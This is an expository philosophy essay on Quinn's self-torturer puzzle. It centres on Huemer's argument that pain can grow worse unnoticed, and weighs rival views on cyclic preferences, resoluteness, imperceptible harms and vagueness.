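# Huemer's resolution of Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer

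## Quinn's self-torturer and the case for rational cyclic preferences

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment in the theory of rational choice, the study of how people should decide given what they want. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the moral philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who takes money for raising his own pain in steps too small to feel. Each step looks worth taking, but if he takes them all, he ends in agony and wishes he had never begun. Most decision theorists hold that a rational person's preferences cannot run in a circle. Quinn thought this man's preferences do run in a circle and are still reasonable.

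The self-torturer has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem. Each of his choices seems to serve him well, but together they serve him badly.

### The device and the offer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, reprinted in Quinn's collection *Morality and Action* (Cambridge University Press, 1994), describes a medical device that passes an electric current through the man's body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and starts at 0. Each week begins with a free trial in which he may compare different settings, after which the dial returns to where it stood. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one setting and receives $10,000. He can never move it down. If he moves it up every week, he reaches the top after 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, with $10 million.

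The self-torturer cannot feel any difference between adjacent settings, but he can feel the difference between settings far enough apart. Near the top, the pain is so bad that he would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to 0. The pain at 1000 need not be extreme at any given moment for this to be true. As White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the device stays on for the rest of his life, and constant pain over decades can ruin a life without being especially intense.

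The weekly trial lets the man feel setting 1000 in the first week, before he has earned a dollar, so ignorance does not explain why he ends up in agony. He does not lack will-power either. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, quotes Quinn's stipulation that no inability prevents the man from stopping at some reasonable point.

Suppose the self-torturer is at setting 412. Moving up one setting will leave him feeling just as he does now and $10,000 richer, so he prefers 413. He would also prefer to move up one setting from 3 or from 900. But he prefers 0 with no money to 1000 with $10 million, as most people would. Quinn added that no trial could identify the first setting that the man likes less than 0, or even the first at which he no longer has a settled preference between that setting and 0.

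### Preferences, utilities and settings that feel alike

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C. If the man prefers setting 2 to setting 1 and setting 1 to setting 0, transitivity requires him to prefer 2 to 0, and presumably he does. But his preferences over the whole dial are cyclic, and therefore not transitive. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1000 over 999, yet he prefers 0 to 1000.

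Orthodox decision theory does not allow rational preferences to be cyclic. It holds that a rational person's preferences can be represented by numbers, called utilities, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. When an option's outcome is uncertain, the option's value is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility *u* multiplied by its probability *p*.

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

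Quinn's self-torturer knows what each setting will bring, so the expected utility of a setting is just its utility. No assignment of utilities can satisfy both his step-by-step preferences, which require u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1000), and his preference for the off position over the top setting, which requires u(1000) < u(0).

Two experiences are indiscriminable for a person who cannot tell them apart by comparing them directly. Adjacent settings are indiscriminable for the self-torturer. But indiscriminability, unlike being the same height, is not transitive. He cannot tell any setting from the next, yet he can tell 0 from 1000. This makes it possible to tell adjacent settings apart indirectly. If he can distinguish 301 from 250 but not 300 from 250, he has found a difference between 300 and 301 that he could not feel by comparing them directly.

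Quinn knew of this method, triangulation, and wanted a dial with steps so small that even triangulation would fail. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, show that no such dial is possible. The man cannot tell setting 0 from setting 1. If triangulation never separates neighbours, then whatever he cannot tell from 1 he cannot tell from 2 either, so he cannot tell 0 from 2. By the same reasoning, he cannot tell 0 from 3, from 4 or, eventually, from 1000, which contradicts the set-up. So triangulation must separate at least one pair of neighbours.

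The case also resembles the sorites, an argument that reaches an absurd conclusion through many harmless-looking steps. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough repetitions five grains are a heap. The argument depends on vagueness, the lack of any apparent sharp boundary between the cases a word applies to and those it does not. Applied to the dial, the argument would be that setting 0 is bearable, and that if a setting is bearable, so is the next, so setting 1000 is bearable. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that Quinn's puzzle is only a sorites, because at each step the man must also judge whether a little more pain is worth the money. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that such a comparative judgement can generate a sorites of its own.

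### The puzzle in numbered premises

One can set the puzzle out in seven premises, the fourth of which follows from the first three.

1. The man cannot tell any two adjacent settings apart by feeling them.
2. If he cannot tell two settings apart by feeling them, neither is more painful than the other.
3. Of two equally painful settings, he reasonably prefers the one that brings more money.
4. So, for every setting below 1000, he reasonably prefers the next setting up.
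5. He reasonably prefers 0 with no money to 1000 with $10 million.
6. Reasonable preferences are transitive.
7. At each choice, a rational person takes the available option that he then prefers.

Premises 4, 5 and 6 cannot all be true. If the self-torturer reasonably prefers every setting to the one below it, and reasonable preferences are transitive, then he must prefer 1000 to 0, which he does not. Giving up transitivity removes the contradiction but not the practical problem, because if he prefers each next setting and always acts on his current preference, he still ends up at 1000.

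Premise 2 can seem too obvious to need stating. Elson remarks that pain is bad only because it feels bad, and a man who feels no difference feels no worse for having taken the money. But premise 4 also has some support that doesn't depend on premise 2. Tenenbaum and Raffman observe that a slight but perceptible increase in pain would also seem worth a large enough sum. Anyone who rejects premise 2 therefore still has to explain why each step seems worth taking.

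Portmore argues that foresight leads to a contradiction for a man who chooses by premise 7, rather than saving him. Suppose the man always does what he ought to do, and knows this about himself. He ought to move from 0 to 1, because he could then stop at 1, which he prefers to 0. But by the same reasoning he ought to move on from 1, and from 2, and so on, so he will. He can therefore see in the first week that his first step would lead him to 1000, which he likes less than 0, so he ought not to take it. The first verdict depends on what he *could* do after the step, and the second on what he *would* do. Portmore ends up rejecting both ways of judging a step.

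Refusing to start is a poor answer, because ten steps would bring $100,000 for almost no pain. White takes it as clear that the self-torturer should go up at least a few steps and stop before the pain gets too bad. A solution to the puzzle must explain why going to the top would be irrational, and how stopping earlier can be rational when the next step always looks better.

### Why Quinn did not call the preferences irrational

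The quickest reply is that the self-torturer's preferences are irrational because they are cyclic, and that he should change them. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this the obstinate solution and find it plainly unsatisfactory, because it doesn't explain what is wrong with valuing money and pain as he does.

Quinn objected that the reply changes the subject. He took rationality to be instrumental, "the slave of the agent's preferences", and he was asking what the man should do given the preferences he has. Portmore adds that the man may be unable to change them. Critics point out that cyclic preferences leave a person open to a money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to him, that together leave him with what he started with and less money. That may be a good reason not to want such preferences, but it doesn't help the man decide whether to turn the dial this week.

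The preferences also look ordinary. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Quinn remarked that most of us resemble the self-torturer in some way. People like to eat and also care how they look. One more bite gives them pleasure without making them look fatter, but very many bites will make them look fatter. He saw similar connections between puffs of smoke and lung cancer, and between pleasant moments of idleness and wasted lives. Portmore extends the list to moral preferences. A government deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions may always prefer to order one fewer, yet still prefer ordering everyone to ordering no one.

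Tenenbaum and Raffman's variant of the case further supports premise 4. Their amnesiac self-torturer forgets each earlier stage, justifiably believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends in agony, yet he seems to have chosen sensibly at every step.

Common patterns of thought can be mistaken, so the familiarity of "one more won't matter" is weak evidence that it is sound. But the examples shift the burden of proof to defenders of transitivity. If they consider the self-torturer irrational, along with nearly everyone who has reasoned this way about everyday choices, they should be able to say which of his preferences is wrong and why.

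### Quinn's solution: decide in advance and keep to it

Quinn kept the preferences and gave up premises 6 and 7. In his view, the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though one more step would then serve his preferences better. Philosophers call this resoluteness, which means keeping to an earlier plan when one now prefers to depart from it.

The self-torturer prefers the next setting up to every setting below 1000, but he prefers 0 to 1000, so no setting is best by his own preferences. A reasonable stopping point therefore has to meet a looser standard, such as giving him a good deal of money while the pain is still easy to live with. He could look for one by comparing only widely spaced settings that he can tell apart, such as 0, 100, 200 and so on. Across these settings, his preferences may well rise to a peak and then fall. Quinn discussed "filtered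 series" of this kind, and Elson finds in that discussion an implicit assumption that the early steps are gains on balance.

Suppose the man plans to stop at 300. When he gets there, he will want to go on to 301. Quinn held that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the later facts, including facts about preferences. The man's plan meets this condition because he knew in the first week that he would want to go on at 300. He could reasonably reconsider if something unexpected happened, such as the payment jumping to $1 million a step or the current beginning to damage his heart, but not merely because he now has a preference that he foresaw and planned around.

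Quinn called this a "quasi-deontological aspect" of rational choice. Deontological ethical theories forbid some acts even when those acts would have better results. Similarly, the man's past decision rules out a step he would now rather take.

It is not obvious where a past decision gets this authority. The man made the plan to serve his own preferences, and at 300 those preferences favour 301. People ordinarily revise a plan if a different one would clearly serve them better when the time comes to act. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of a woman who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind on arrival, moves to 26 and stops there for good. She has more money, cannot tell her pain from the pain she planned for, and prefers 26 to 25. What did she do wrong? The natural answer, which later planning theorists such as Michael Bratman have developed, is that someone who abandons one stopping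 point will abandon the next. But this woman did stop, and a rational person who can see that the top of the dial is unacceptable has some reason to expect that she will stop too.

White raises a different objection, which seems to me harder to meet.

White imagines a self-torturer who never makes a plan. The man assumes that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and ends up at setting 1000. He has plainly made a mistake, but no principle about keeping to plans can explain it, because he had no plan to break. One could blame him for failing to plan, but White notes that another man without a plan might happen to stop in time and so avoid the central error. Quinn's proposal therefore works better as advice on avoiding trouble than as an account of what is irrational about going to the highest setting.

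Quinn also departs from orthodox theory in two ways, giving up both transitivity and the rule of choosing what one now prefers. The alternative is to find a fault in the step-by-step preferences. White observes that defenders of orthodoxy must deny that the man may always accept the higher of two adjacent settings, even when it is the only offer he will get. Michael Huemer defends orthodoxy in chapter 4 of *Paradox Lost* (2018), a book of proposed solutions to philosophical paradoxes. He attacks premise 2 by arguing that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

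## Huemer's main claim: pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing

In *Paradox Lost*, Huemer offers solutions to ten paradoxes without revising classical logic or decision theory. For the self-torturer, he rejects premise 2, the claim that settings the self-torturer cannot tell apart by feeling them are equally painful. Rejecting any one of the conflicting claims would restore consistency, but Huemer thinks a solution should also explain the error well enough that the false step no longer looks true.

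Chappell (2011) gave an earlier version of this answer in a blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, arguing that the man's pain may increase without his being able to tell. A commenter, Joe Rachiele, objected that this was no better than advising the man to care only about money, which would also make his preferences consistent. Chappell replied that a solution must reject a claim that one can plausibly reject, and that no one could plausibly think it rational to care only about money. So an argument against premise 2 has to make it believable that the premise is false.

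### From agony at the top to unnoticed steps

The argument starts from the top of the dial. One can reconstruct it as follows, writing p(i) for how painful setting i is.

1. Setting 1000 hurts more than setting 0, so p(1000) > p(0).
2. If no step changed the pain, then p(0) = p(1) = p(2) and so on up to p(1000), and setting 1000 would hurt no more than setting 0.
3. So at least one step makes the pain worse.
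4. The man cannot feel the difference between any two adjacent settings, so at least one step makes his pain worse without his noticing.

The conclusion requires only one step to make the pain worse, but the self-torturer would almost certainly notice a single step from comfort to agony. The increase must therefore be spread over several steps. If he would notice any increase larger than a fiftieth of the total, at least fifty steps must make the pain worse.

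Line 2 assumes that "exactly as painful as" is transitive. Rachiele objected to a similar assumption in Chappell's post, saying that "just as good as" may be a relation between two things without being a claim that they contain identical amounts of value. Someone who takes this view about pain can say that each setting is just as painful as the one before and that the last is still far more painful than the first. Chappell assumed the transitivity of "better than" without argument, while Huemer has separate arguments for it. Even without those arguments, it is hard to believe that the man could be in agony after a thousand changes if none of them had made his pain any worse.

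### What the climb costs per step

An unnoticed increase in pain might still be worth accepting for $10,000, so the argument so far does not refute premise 4. Huemer challenges that premise directly with a second argument, about averages.

The man would gladly give back $10 million to return to 0, so the harm from all 1,000 steps is worse for him than losing $10 million. Suppose it is as bad as losing $15 million. The average step then does him $15,000 worth of harm. At least one step must do at least that much harm, and he should refuse that step because it pays him only $10,000.

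Dollars are a slightly awkward measure here, because an extra $10,000 means less to a man who already has $9 million. Utilities avoid the problem. If u(i) is the utility of stopping at setting i with the money earned by then, the changes add up like this:

[u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1000) − u(999)] = u(1000) − u(0)

The intermediate terms cancel. The right-hand side is negative because the self-torturer likes the top setting less than the bottom one, so at least one bracket on the left must also be negative.

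This argument assumes what Quinn denies if the cost of a step means the smallest payment for which the man would accept it. Suppose a payment of c₁ would leave him indifferent between 0 and 1, a further c₂ would leave him indifferent between 1 and 2, and so on. Only if his preferences are transitive does it follow that all thousand payments together would leave him indifferent between 0 and 1000, and the preferences of Quinn's man are not transitive. He would take any single step for a dollar, so by this measure the steps cost him at most $1,000 altogether, while going from 0 to 1000 costs him more than $10 million. Adding up the payments only redescribes his cyclic preferences. Using utilities instead doesn't help, because no assignment of utilities fits cyclic preferences.

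The argument is stronger if it measures the harm of a step by how much worse off the step leaves him, rather than by how much money he would accept for it. If a room warms from 15 to 25 degrees too slowly for anyone to notice, the small increases still add up to ten degrees, regardless of anyone's preferences. If pain is a quantity in the same way, its increases add up as well. This still assumes that "more painful than" is transitive and, once money is involved, that "worse for him than" is transitive. These assumptions are easier to accept than a ban on cyclic preferences, because people often want incompatible things, but it is hard to imagine amounts of pain forming a cycle. The averaging argument shows that if there is a fact about how well off each setting leaves the man, then at least one step makes him worse off overall, even if it seems worthwhile. It doesn't prove transitivity to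 someone who doubts it.

An increase in pain too small to notice could outweigh $10,000 if it lasts long enough. Another of Chappell's commenters thought that a large, noticeable gain must matter more than a tiny, unnoticeable pain. Chappell answered that a tiny increase may be large when its duration is counted, and that a noticeable gain can still be fairly trivial. A man with forty years to live will spend about 350,000 hours at the setting where he stops, so $10,000 comes to less than three cents an hour. The full $10 million comes to about $28.50 for each hour of agony.

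The point about duration also matters for Tenenbaum and Raffman's variant, in which each increase in pain is slight but perceptible and the payment is large enough to seem worth it. A man who feels every step has not overlooked any pain, so his mistake cannot be accepting premise 2. If the total pain is bad enough, the averaging argument still implies that he accepted a bad bargain somewhere. Huemer's claim about unnoticed pain therefore explains Quinn's own case better than this variant, which needs a different explanation. Perhaps the man weighs a moment's slight discomfort against the whole $10,000 and forgets that the pain will last for decades.

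### The objection that a pain is only as bad as it feels

The most natural objection to Huemer is that a pain is bad only because of how it feels. Other harms can be hidden. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) mentions a dose of radiation that gives someone cancer many years later without anyone knowing the cause. The radiation clearly harms the victim, who does notice the cancer. But Quinn's device, as the objector understands it, does harm only through the sensation it causes. In the weekly trial the man can go back and forth between settings 412 and 413, paying full attention, and he notices no difference. Setting 413 doesn't seem to feel worse, and the objector holds that a pain can't be worse in any other way. An increase in pain that nobody feels therefore seems impossible.

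One can reply that a pain is as bad as it feels, but that the man can be wrong about how it feels. Chappell traces the confusion to the word "seem". Two experiences can seem the same in the sense that the man judges them to be alike, or in the sense that there is no difference in what it is like to have them. He can judge them to be alike even when they feel different. He never has both pains at once, so he has to compare the pain at setting 413 with his memory of the pain at 412, which may have lost some detail. On this account, 413 can feel slightly worse to him without his judging that it does.

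This partly meets Huemer's standard, because it explains why premise 2 looked true. If a person can't tell two pains apart, the difference between them is usually small, and treating it as zero once does little harm. But the errors add up if repeated, just as someone who rounds 40 cents down to zero on each of a thousand bills loses $400.

Parfit had defended imperceptible harms and benefits before Quinn published his puzzle. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from intense thirst, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred altruists have already poured. By assumption, none of the men could now notice the effect of one more pint in the cart. Parfit considers two claims:

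- (A) Someone's pain cannot become better or worse if he could not possibly notice any difference.
- (B) "At least as bad as", applied to pains, is transitive.

(A) implies that each man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. (B) then implies that it is at least as bad with 1,000 pints as with 100. A man who drinks a whole pint would therefore get no more relief than a man who drinks a tenth of one, which is absurd. Parfit rejects (A), mainly because of this result. He holds that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and he thinks that someone can mind a pain slightly less without noticing the change. He also points out that people make very small mistakes in reporting other experiences, which makes it plausible that they make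 them about pain too.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, finds this use of transitivity suspect. She asks what is supposed to be transitive if a person can be mistaken about his own pain. She argues that we need a "fix" on the pains themselves to know that people use "at least as bad as" consistently, and that Parfit has given this up by allowing the sufferer to be wrong. She also reports that Parfit had by then admitted to misstating his argument from mistakes about pain.

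Her challenge has force against anyone who says only that there is more pain than the man can detect. But if 413 is worse because the man more strongly wants it to stop, as Parfit's account suggests, the difference might show in his behavior. Over many trials, he might reach for the dial slightly sooner at 413 than at 412, without ever being able to say which was which.

The man can also detect the difference between neighbouring settings by triangulation, comparing both with a third. Suppose, for simplicity, that he can tell two settings apart exactly when they are at least 51 steps apart. Then for every pair of neighbours on the dial, there is a third setting that he can tell from one but not the other. He can tell 250 from 301 but not from 300, for example, and 51 from 0 but not from 1. He can therefore detect the difference between 300 and 301, though not by comparing those two settings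 alone. Another reader of Chappell's post concluded that two experiences feel the same only if they compare in the same way with every other experience, and Chappell liked this formulation.

An objector can answer that the man is going to live at setting 301, so he has no reason to care how it would feel compared with 250. The comparison may not matter to him in itself. But the fact that 300 and 301 compare differently with 250 needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that 301 hurts slightly more than 300.

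Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, applied this line of thought to Quinn's puzzle. Since the lowest and highest settings feel different, at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different too. Arntzenius and McCarthy used their diagnosis of Quinn's mistake to address moral puzzles in which many people each receive a harm or benefit that is very small or supposedly imperceptible. The two problems have the same structure, except that in the moral cases many people may each contribute a little to a great harm, while the self-torturer makes all the contributions himself.

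Parfit's own example of torturers shows what follows from keeping (A). In his Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead turns the switch once on each of a thousand victims, who suffer just as much as before. If a pain can't become imperceptibly worse, none of these later torturers makes anyone's pain worse. Parfit thinks they still act wrongly, because together they inflict great suffering. He concludes that whether one gives up (A) or (B) makes little moral difference.

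This makes more difference for the self-torturer, because if he keeps (A), he can criticise his series of choices as a whole but not any step in it, which leaves him close to Quinn. To reject premise 4, he needs a step that is bad on its own. Parfit tests this with a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer turns the switch once on each victim, knowing that none will notice. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree and calls their view "not implausible". White's single-offer version of Quinn's puzzle raises the same question, with money added. Intuition alone doesn't settle whether one unnoticed increase in pain matters.

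### A lottery over the settings

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, addresses the problem without assuming that people can be mistaken about their pain or that "exactly as painful as" is transitive. He imagines a thousand people who each decide whether to raise a hand. If *i* of them do, a "discomfort machine" zaps a victim at level *i*. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1000 causes horrible discomfort, but the victim can't tell consecutive levels apart. A tempting argument starts from the claim that no level is worse for the victim than the one just below it, which Elga calls No Threshold, and concludes that each person may raise a hand.

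His argument against it uses a fair lottery that draws a number from 1 to 1000. Suppose the victim can hold either a red ticket or a white one. The red ticket gives the level equal to the number drawn, and the white ticket gives the level just below it. If 1 comes up, for example, red gives level 1 and white gives level 0.

If No Threshold is true, the victim is no worse off with the red ticket, whatever number comes up. Under a principle Elga calls Permissible, when only one person's well-being is at stake, an act is permissible if that person is no worse off in any possible state of the world. So it would be permissible to give the victim the red ticket instead of the white one, and Elga argues that the red ticket therefore can't be worse for the victim.

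Both tickets give a one-in-a-thousand chance of each level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the white ticket's remaining chance is of level 0 and the red ticket's is of level 1000. Changing from white to red therefore swaps a chance of no discomfort for an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is a change for the worse. So No Threshold and Permissible can't both be true, and anyone who keeps Permissible must accept that some level is worse than the one below it.

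Elga takes care not to assume transitivity in the step about equal chances. He compares a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion with one that has the same chance of bringing a year of extreme discomfort. The second ticket is worse, and it stays worse if both tickets also carry the same chances of the same other prizes. He argues that this holds even if no one can put those other prizes on a numerical scale, and even if "not worse than" fails to be transitive among them.

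Elga's case involves no money, but we can add it by letting each level on the tickets stand for one of the self-torturer's settings together with the money he would have earned by then. If no step up the dial leaves him worse off once he is paid, he is no worse off with the red ticket whatever number comes up. But the red ticket only replaces a chance of setting 0 and no money with an equal chance of setting 1000 and $10 million, which he likes far less. So at least one step must leave him worse off even after he is paid $10,000. The averaging argument reaches the same conclusion, but this argument does so without adding up any harms.

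A defender of Quinn can still reject one of the principles about lotteries. He might say that the man should refuse the red ticket even though, whatever number comes up, it gives him something he prefers. Or he might say that the man should accept it even though it only exchanges a chance of the bottom setting for an equal chance of the top one. Both seem harder to believe than the claim that a small increase in pain can go unnoticed. Elga's argument doesn't show why a step would be worse, so it needs an explanation like Huemer's. It also doesn't identify the step, and Elga notes that on some theories of vagueness there may be no particular step of which it is true that it is worse.

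## Choosing where to stop when the boundary is vague

If some steps up the dial leave the self-torturer worse off, he should take the steps that are worth the money and stop before the ones that aren't. Elson's version of this orthodox rule is that he should keep advancing while the value of his money rises faster than the badness of his pain, and stop where the badness begins to rise faster.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose that living at setting n is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to him however rich he is. Stopping at n then leaves him better off than he was at 0 by

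10,000n − 20n² dollars.

Moving from setting n to n + 1 brings the self-torturer $10,000 and adds 20(2n + 1) dollars' worth of pain. The first step adds only $20 worth. The step from 249 to 250 adds $9,980 worth, so he should take it. The next step adds $10,020 worth, so he should stop at 250.

| Setting | Money earned | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
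| 200 | $2,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 300 | $3,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

Above setting 500, the self-torturer would rather never have begun, but by then he is 250 steps past the best setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a person may not reach this tipping point before she would gladly return all the money. The averaging argument rules that out if each setting has a utility.

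The self-torturer loses little by narrowly missing the best stopping point, which is 250. The loss in dollars is 20 times the square of the distance from 250, so stopping at 260 costs him $2,000 and stopping at 300 costs him $50,000, out of a possible $1.25 million.

The best setting lies in the middle of the dial only because the pain added by later steps outweighs more money than the pain added by earlier ones. If the pain added by every step were as bad for him as losing $20,000, he should stay at 0, and if it were only as bad as losing $5,000, he should go to the top. A middle setting could also be best if the pain rose evenly but each further $10,000 mattered less to him as he grew richer.

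### Estimating the cost of the pain

The man may not know how bad the pain will be for him. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that setting n costs him 10n² dollars and that it costs him 30n². The expected cost is again 20n², so stopping at 250 still has the highest expected value given what he knows. If the lower figure is right, he ends up $1,875,000 ahead, when he could have made $2.5 million by going on to 500. If the higher figure is right, he ends up $625,000 ahead, when he could have made about $833,000 by stopping at 167. Learning the true figure before he started would be worth about $417,000 to him on average, so he has good reason to use the free weekly trials.

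The self-torturer can't tell by feel how much worse setting 251 is than 250, but he can compare 200 with 300 and ask how much money would make up for spending the rest of his life at the higher setting. In the original illustration the answer is $1 million, exactly what those hundred steps pay. He would need $600,000 for the hundred steps before them and $1.4 million for the hundred after, so he can infer that the best setting is near 250. Like the averaging argument, this method assumes that the harms of single steps add up.

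Arntzenius and McCarthy suggested a way to measure the small differences in pain between settings. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. At one setting he might choose "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy think he should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. He would need more than 60,000 trials at each setting to detect a difference that small by the usual statistical standards, so he would do better to compare distant settings and fit a curve through the results.

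Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. But even if he doesn't care about the frequencies in themselves, they matter as evidence about his pain, as they do in triangulation.

### Must there be a last step worth taking?

The illustration has an exact tipping point because it uses exact numbers, but people's concern for their own comfort is less precise. The man may be unable to say whether a life at setting 250 is as bad as losing $1.25 million or $1.3 million, and there may be no fact of the matter.

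There is nevertheless a simple argument that a sharp boundary must exist. Suppose every sentence of the form "the step from n to n + 1 is worth taking" is either true or false. It is true of the first step and false of the last, so there must be a first step of which it is false. Tenenbaum and Raffman think every orthodox solution implies either such a boundary or a stretch of indifference with sharp edges, and they find this hard to believe.

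The same argument would prove that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. Philosophers called epistemicists accept this conclusion and hold that we can't know which grain it is. Watson (2026) calls epistemicism the most conservative way to reject the claim that one small change never matters, because it keeps the principle that every statement is true or false. On this view, as Elson notes, the self-torturer is ignorant of some of his own preferences. He can treat the best setting like any other unknown quantity.

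Huemer keeps classical logic, in which every proposition is true or false, but he needn't accept a hidden boundary for every vague word. A proposition is what a sentence states, and he concludes in *Paradox Lost* that most English sentences fail to express one, mainly because they are vague. In his view, the sorites argument fails because its sentences don't state anything definite enough for logic to apply to. *Vague, So Untrue* (Braun and Sider, 2007) defends a similar view and compares vagueness to ambiguity. A vague word has many candidate meanings, and our usage doesn't single one out, so a sentence containing it has no unique meaning and is neither true nor false.

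How far Huemer is committed to a sharp stopping point depends on which part of the bargain is vague. His reply to Quinn requires definite facts about whether one setting hurts more than another. These can exist even if "painful" is vague, just as one man can be definitely taller than another when neither is clearly tall. If the amounts of pain, the value of the money and the rate at which the self-torturer trades one against the other were all exact, there would have to be an exact best setting (or a tie). But classical logic doesn't require the rate to be exact. If it isn't, "the step from 250 to 251 is worth taking" may not express a proposition, in which case there is no fact about whether it is worth taking for the self-torturer to discover.

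This raises a difficulty for his own claims, since "at least one step leaves the man worse off" is also vague. It would help him to adopt Braun and Sider's suggestion that a sentence is approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise. However one makes the man's concerns precise, he is worse off at 1000 than at 0, so some step must have made him worse off. The sentence is therefore approximately true, even if no sentence that names a particular step near the boundary is.

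Vagueness of this kind makes little difference to the advice. Suppose the cost of setting n is vague between 19n² and 21n² dollars. The best setting is then 263 on the lowest figure and 238 on the highest, and no setting between them is definitely best. But on every figure in the range, stopping at 250 comes within about $3,300 of the best result. Elson thinks the self-torturer should just pick a setting in the vague zone, because stopping there leaves it indeterminate whether he has done the best he could, while stopping outside it means he definitely hasn't. Elson admits that this reasoning can fail, since a sure 80 units of utility are better than a result that is indeterminate between 100 and 10. The self-torturer doesn't face this problem, because the settings near the best one are all nearly as good.

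A sharp boundary also seems less incredible given how little changes there. In the original illustration, the last good step leaves the man $20 better off and the next leaves him $20 worse off. Orthodox theory doesn't have the strange implication that a single step turns an excellent bargain into a terrible one.

### Vague projects and single offers

Orthodoxy is harder to defend well above the boundary. In the illustration, the next step from setting 800 costs $32,020, so the man should refuse $10,000 for it even if he will never get another offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject verdicts of this kind. Their principle of Non-Segmentation requires the self-torturer to stop before the end of the series, but allows him to accept any single step offered in isolation.

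Their example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection of a drug, which will make his back very slightly worse. He won't notice the change, and they will never ask him again. It seems that Barry may take the money, even if his pain is already at a level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped.

Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the difference through what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. An author must work on many occasions, but no particular hour is necessary. On a Sunday afternoon she can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she makes that choice every time, she will never write it. They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Someone who has skipped six must stop at the seventh, whereas an author never reaches a last hour in which she must write.

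On their account, a vague project brings one requirement and many permissions. The author must do enough work over the whole period, and at any moment she may work even though she would rather do something else. The self-torturer has two projects, living relatively free of pain and making money. He may therefore refuse an offer even if he would prefer at that moment to accept it, and he is irrational if he never uses that permission. His mistake lies in the whole series of choices and not in any one of them. Barry faces only one choice, so his wish for a relatively pain-free life gives him no permission to refuse.

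This account fits ordinary judgements about both men and doesn't require a best setting. But it doesn't specify when the self-torturer should use his permission. White imagines an academic who learns that a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation. If she stayed in her office, she could do some of the typing her article requires, but she could do it just as well at home. She clearly ought to leave. The natural explanation is that leaving does a lot for one of her projects, while typing now makes no real difference to the other. If the self-torturer reasoned this way, he would take the money every week, since $10,000 helps one of his projects and one refusal makes no appreciable difference to the other. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that some permissions give way to stronger reasons, but White finds no explanation in their paper of why the self-torturer's permission doesn't.

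An orthodox critic can also deny that avoiding pain is a vague project. Chappell (2016) argues in *Do we have Vague Projects?* that our interest in avoiding pain is graded. The self-torturer would always like less pain, and each reduction is worth something to him. He doesn't aim at some vague level of sufficient comfort. Chappell finds it equally strange for an author to aim at a book that meets some vague standard of sufficiency.

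Elson compares the self-torturer with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path. A cairn that is too small is useless, so if the shepherd has waited too long to finish one by nightfall, he may as well keep enjoying himself. But a self-torturer who has gone too far shouldn't continue to the highest setting, because every further step makes his life worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a project stops giving permissions when a person can no longer achieve it. Once the self-torturer has gone too far, they would need to find him a new project, such as avoiding still worse pain, and perhaps another one later. If he simply wants less pain, he has a reason to stop wherever he is.

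Tenenbaum and Raffman have a better objection in a case where no step is worse than the one before. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and always gives the same pleasure. Orthodox theory then seems to allow a smoker only two policies, never smoking or always smoking. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and quit. If, for illustration, the chance is one in 100,000 and the cancer is as bad as losing $5 million, the expected harm of each cigarette is equivalent to losing $50. A smoker who values the pleasure at $5 should refuse even the first. That verdict sounds severe, but smoking ten would leave him only the equivalent of $450 worse off, and a small mistake is easy to confuse with no mistake. Smoking a few can be reasonable if the first ones give him much more pleasure than the rest.

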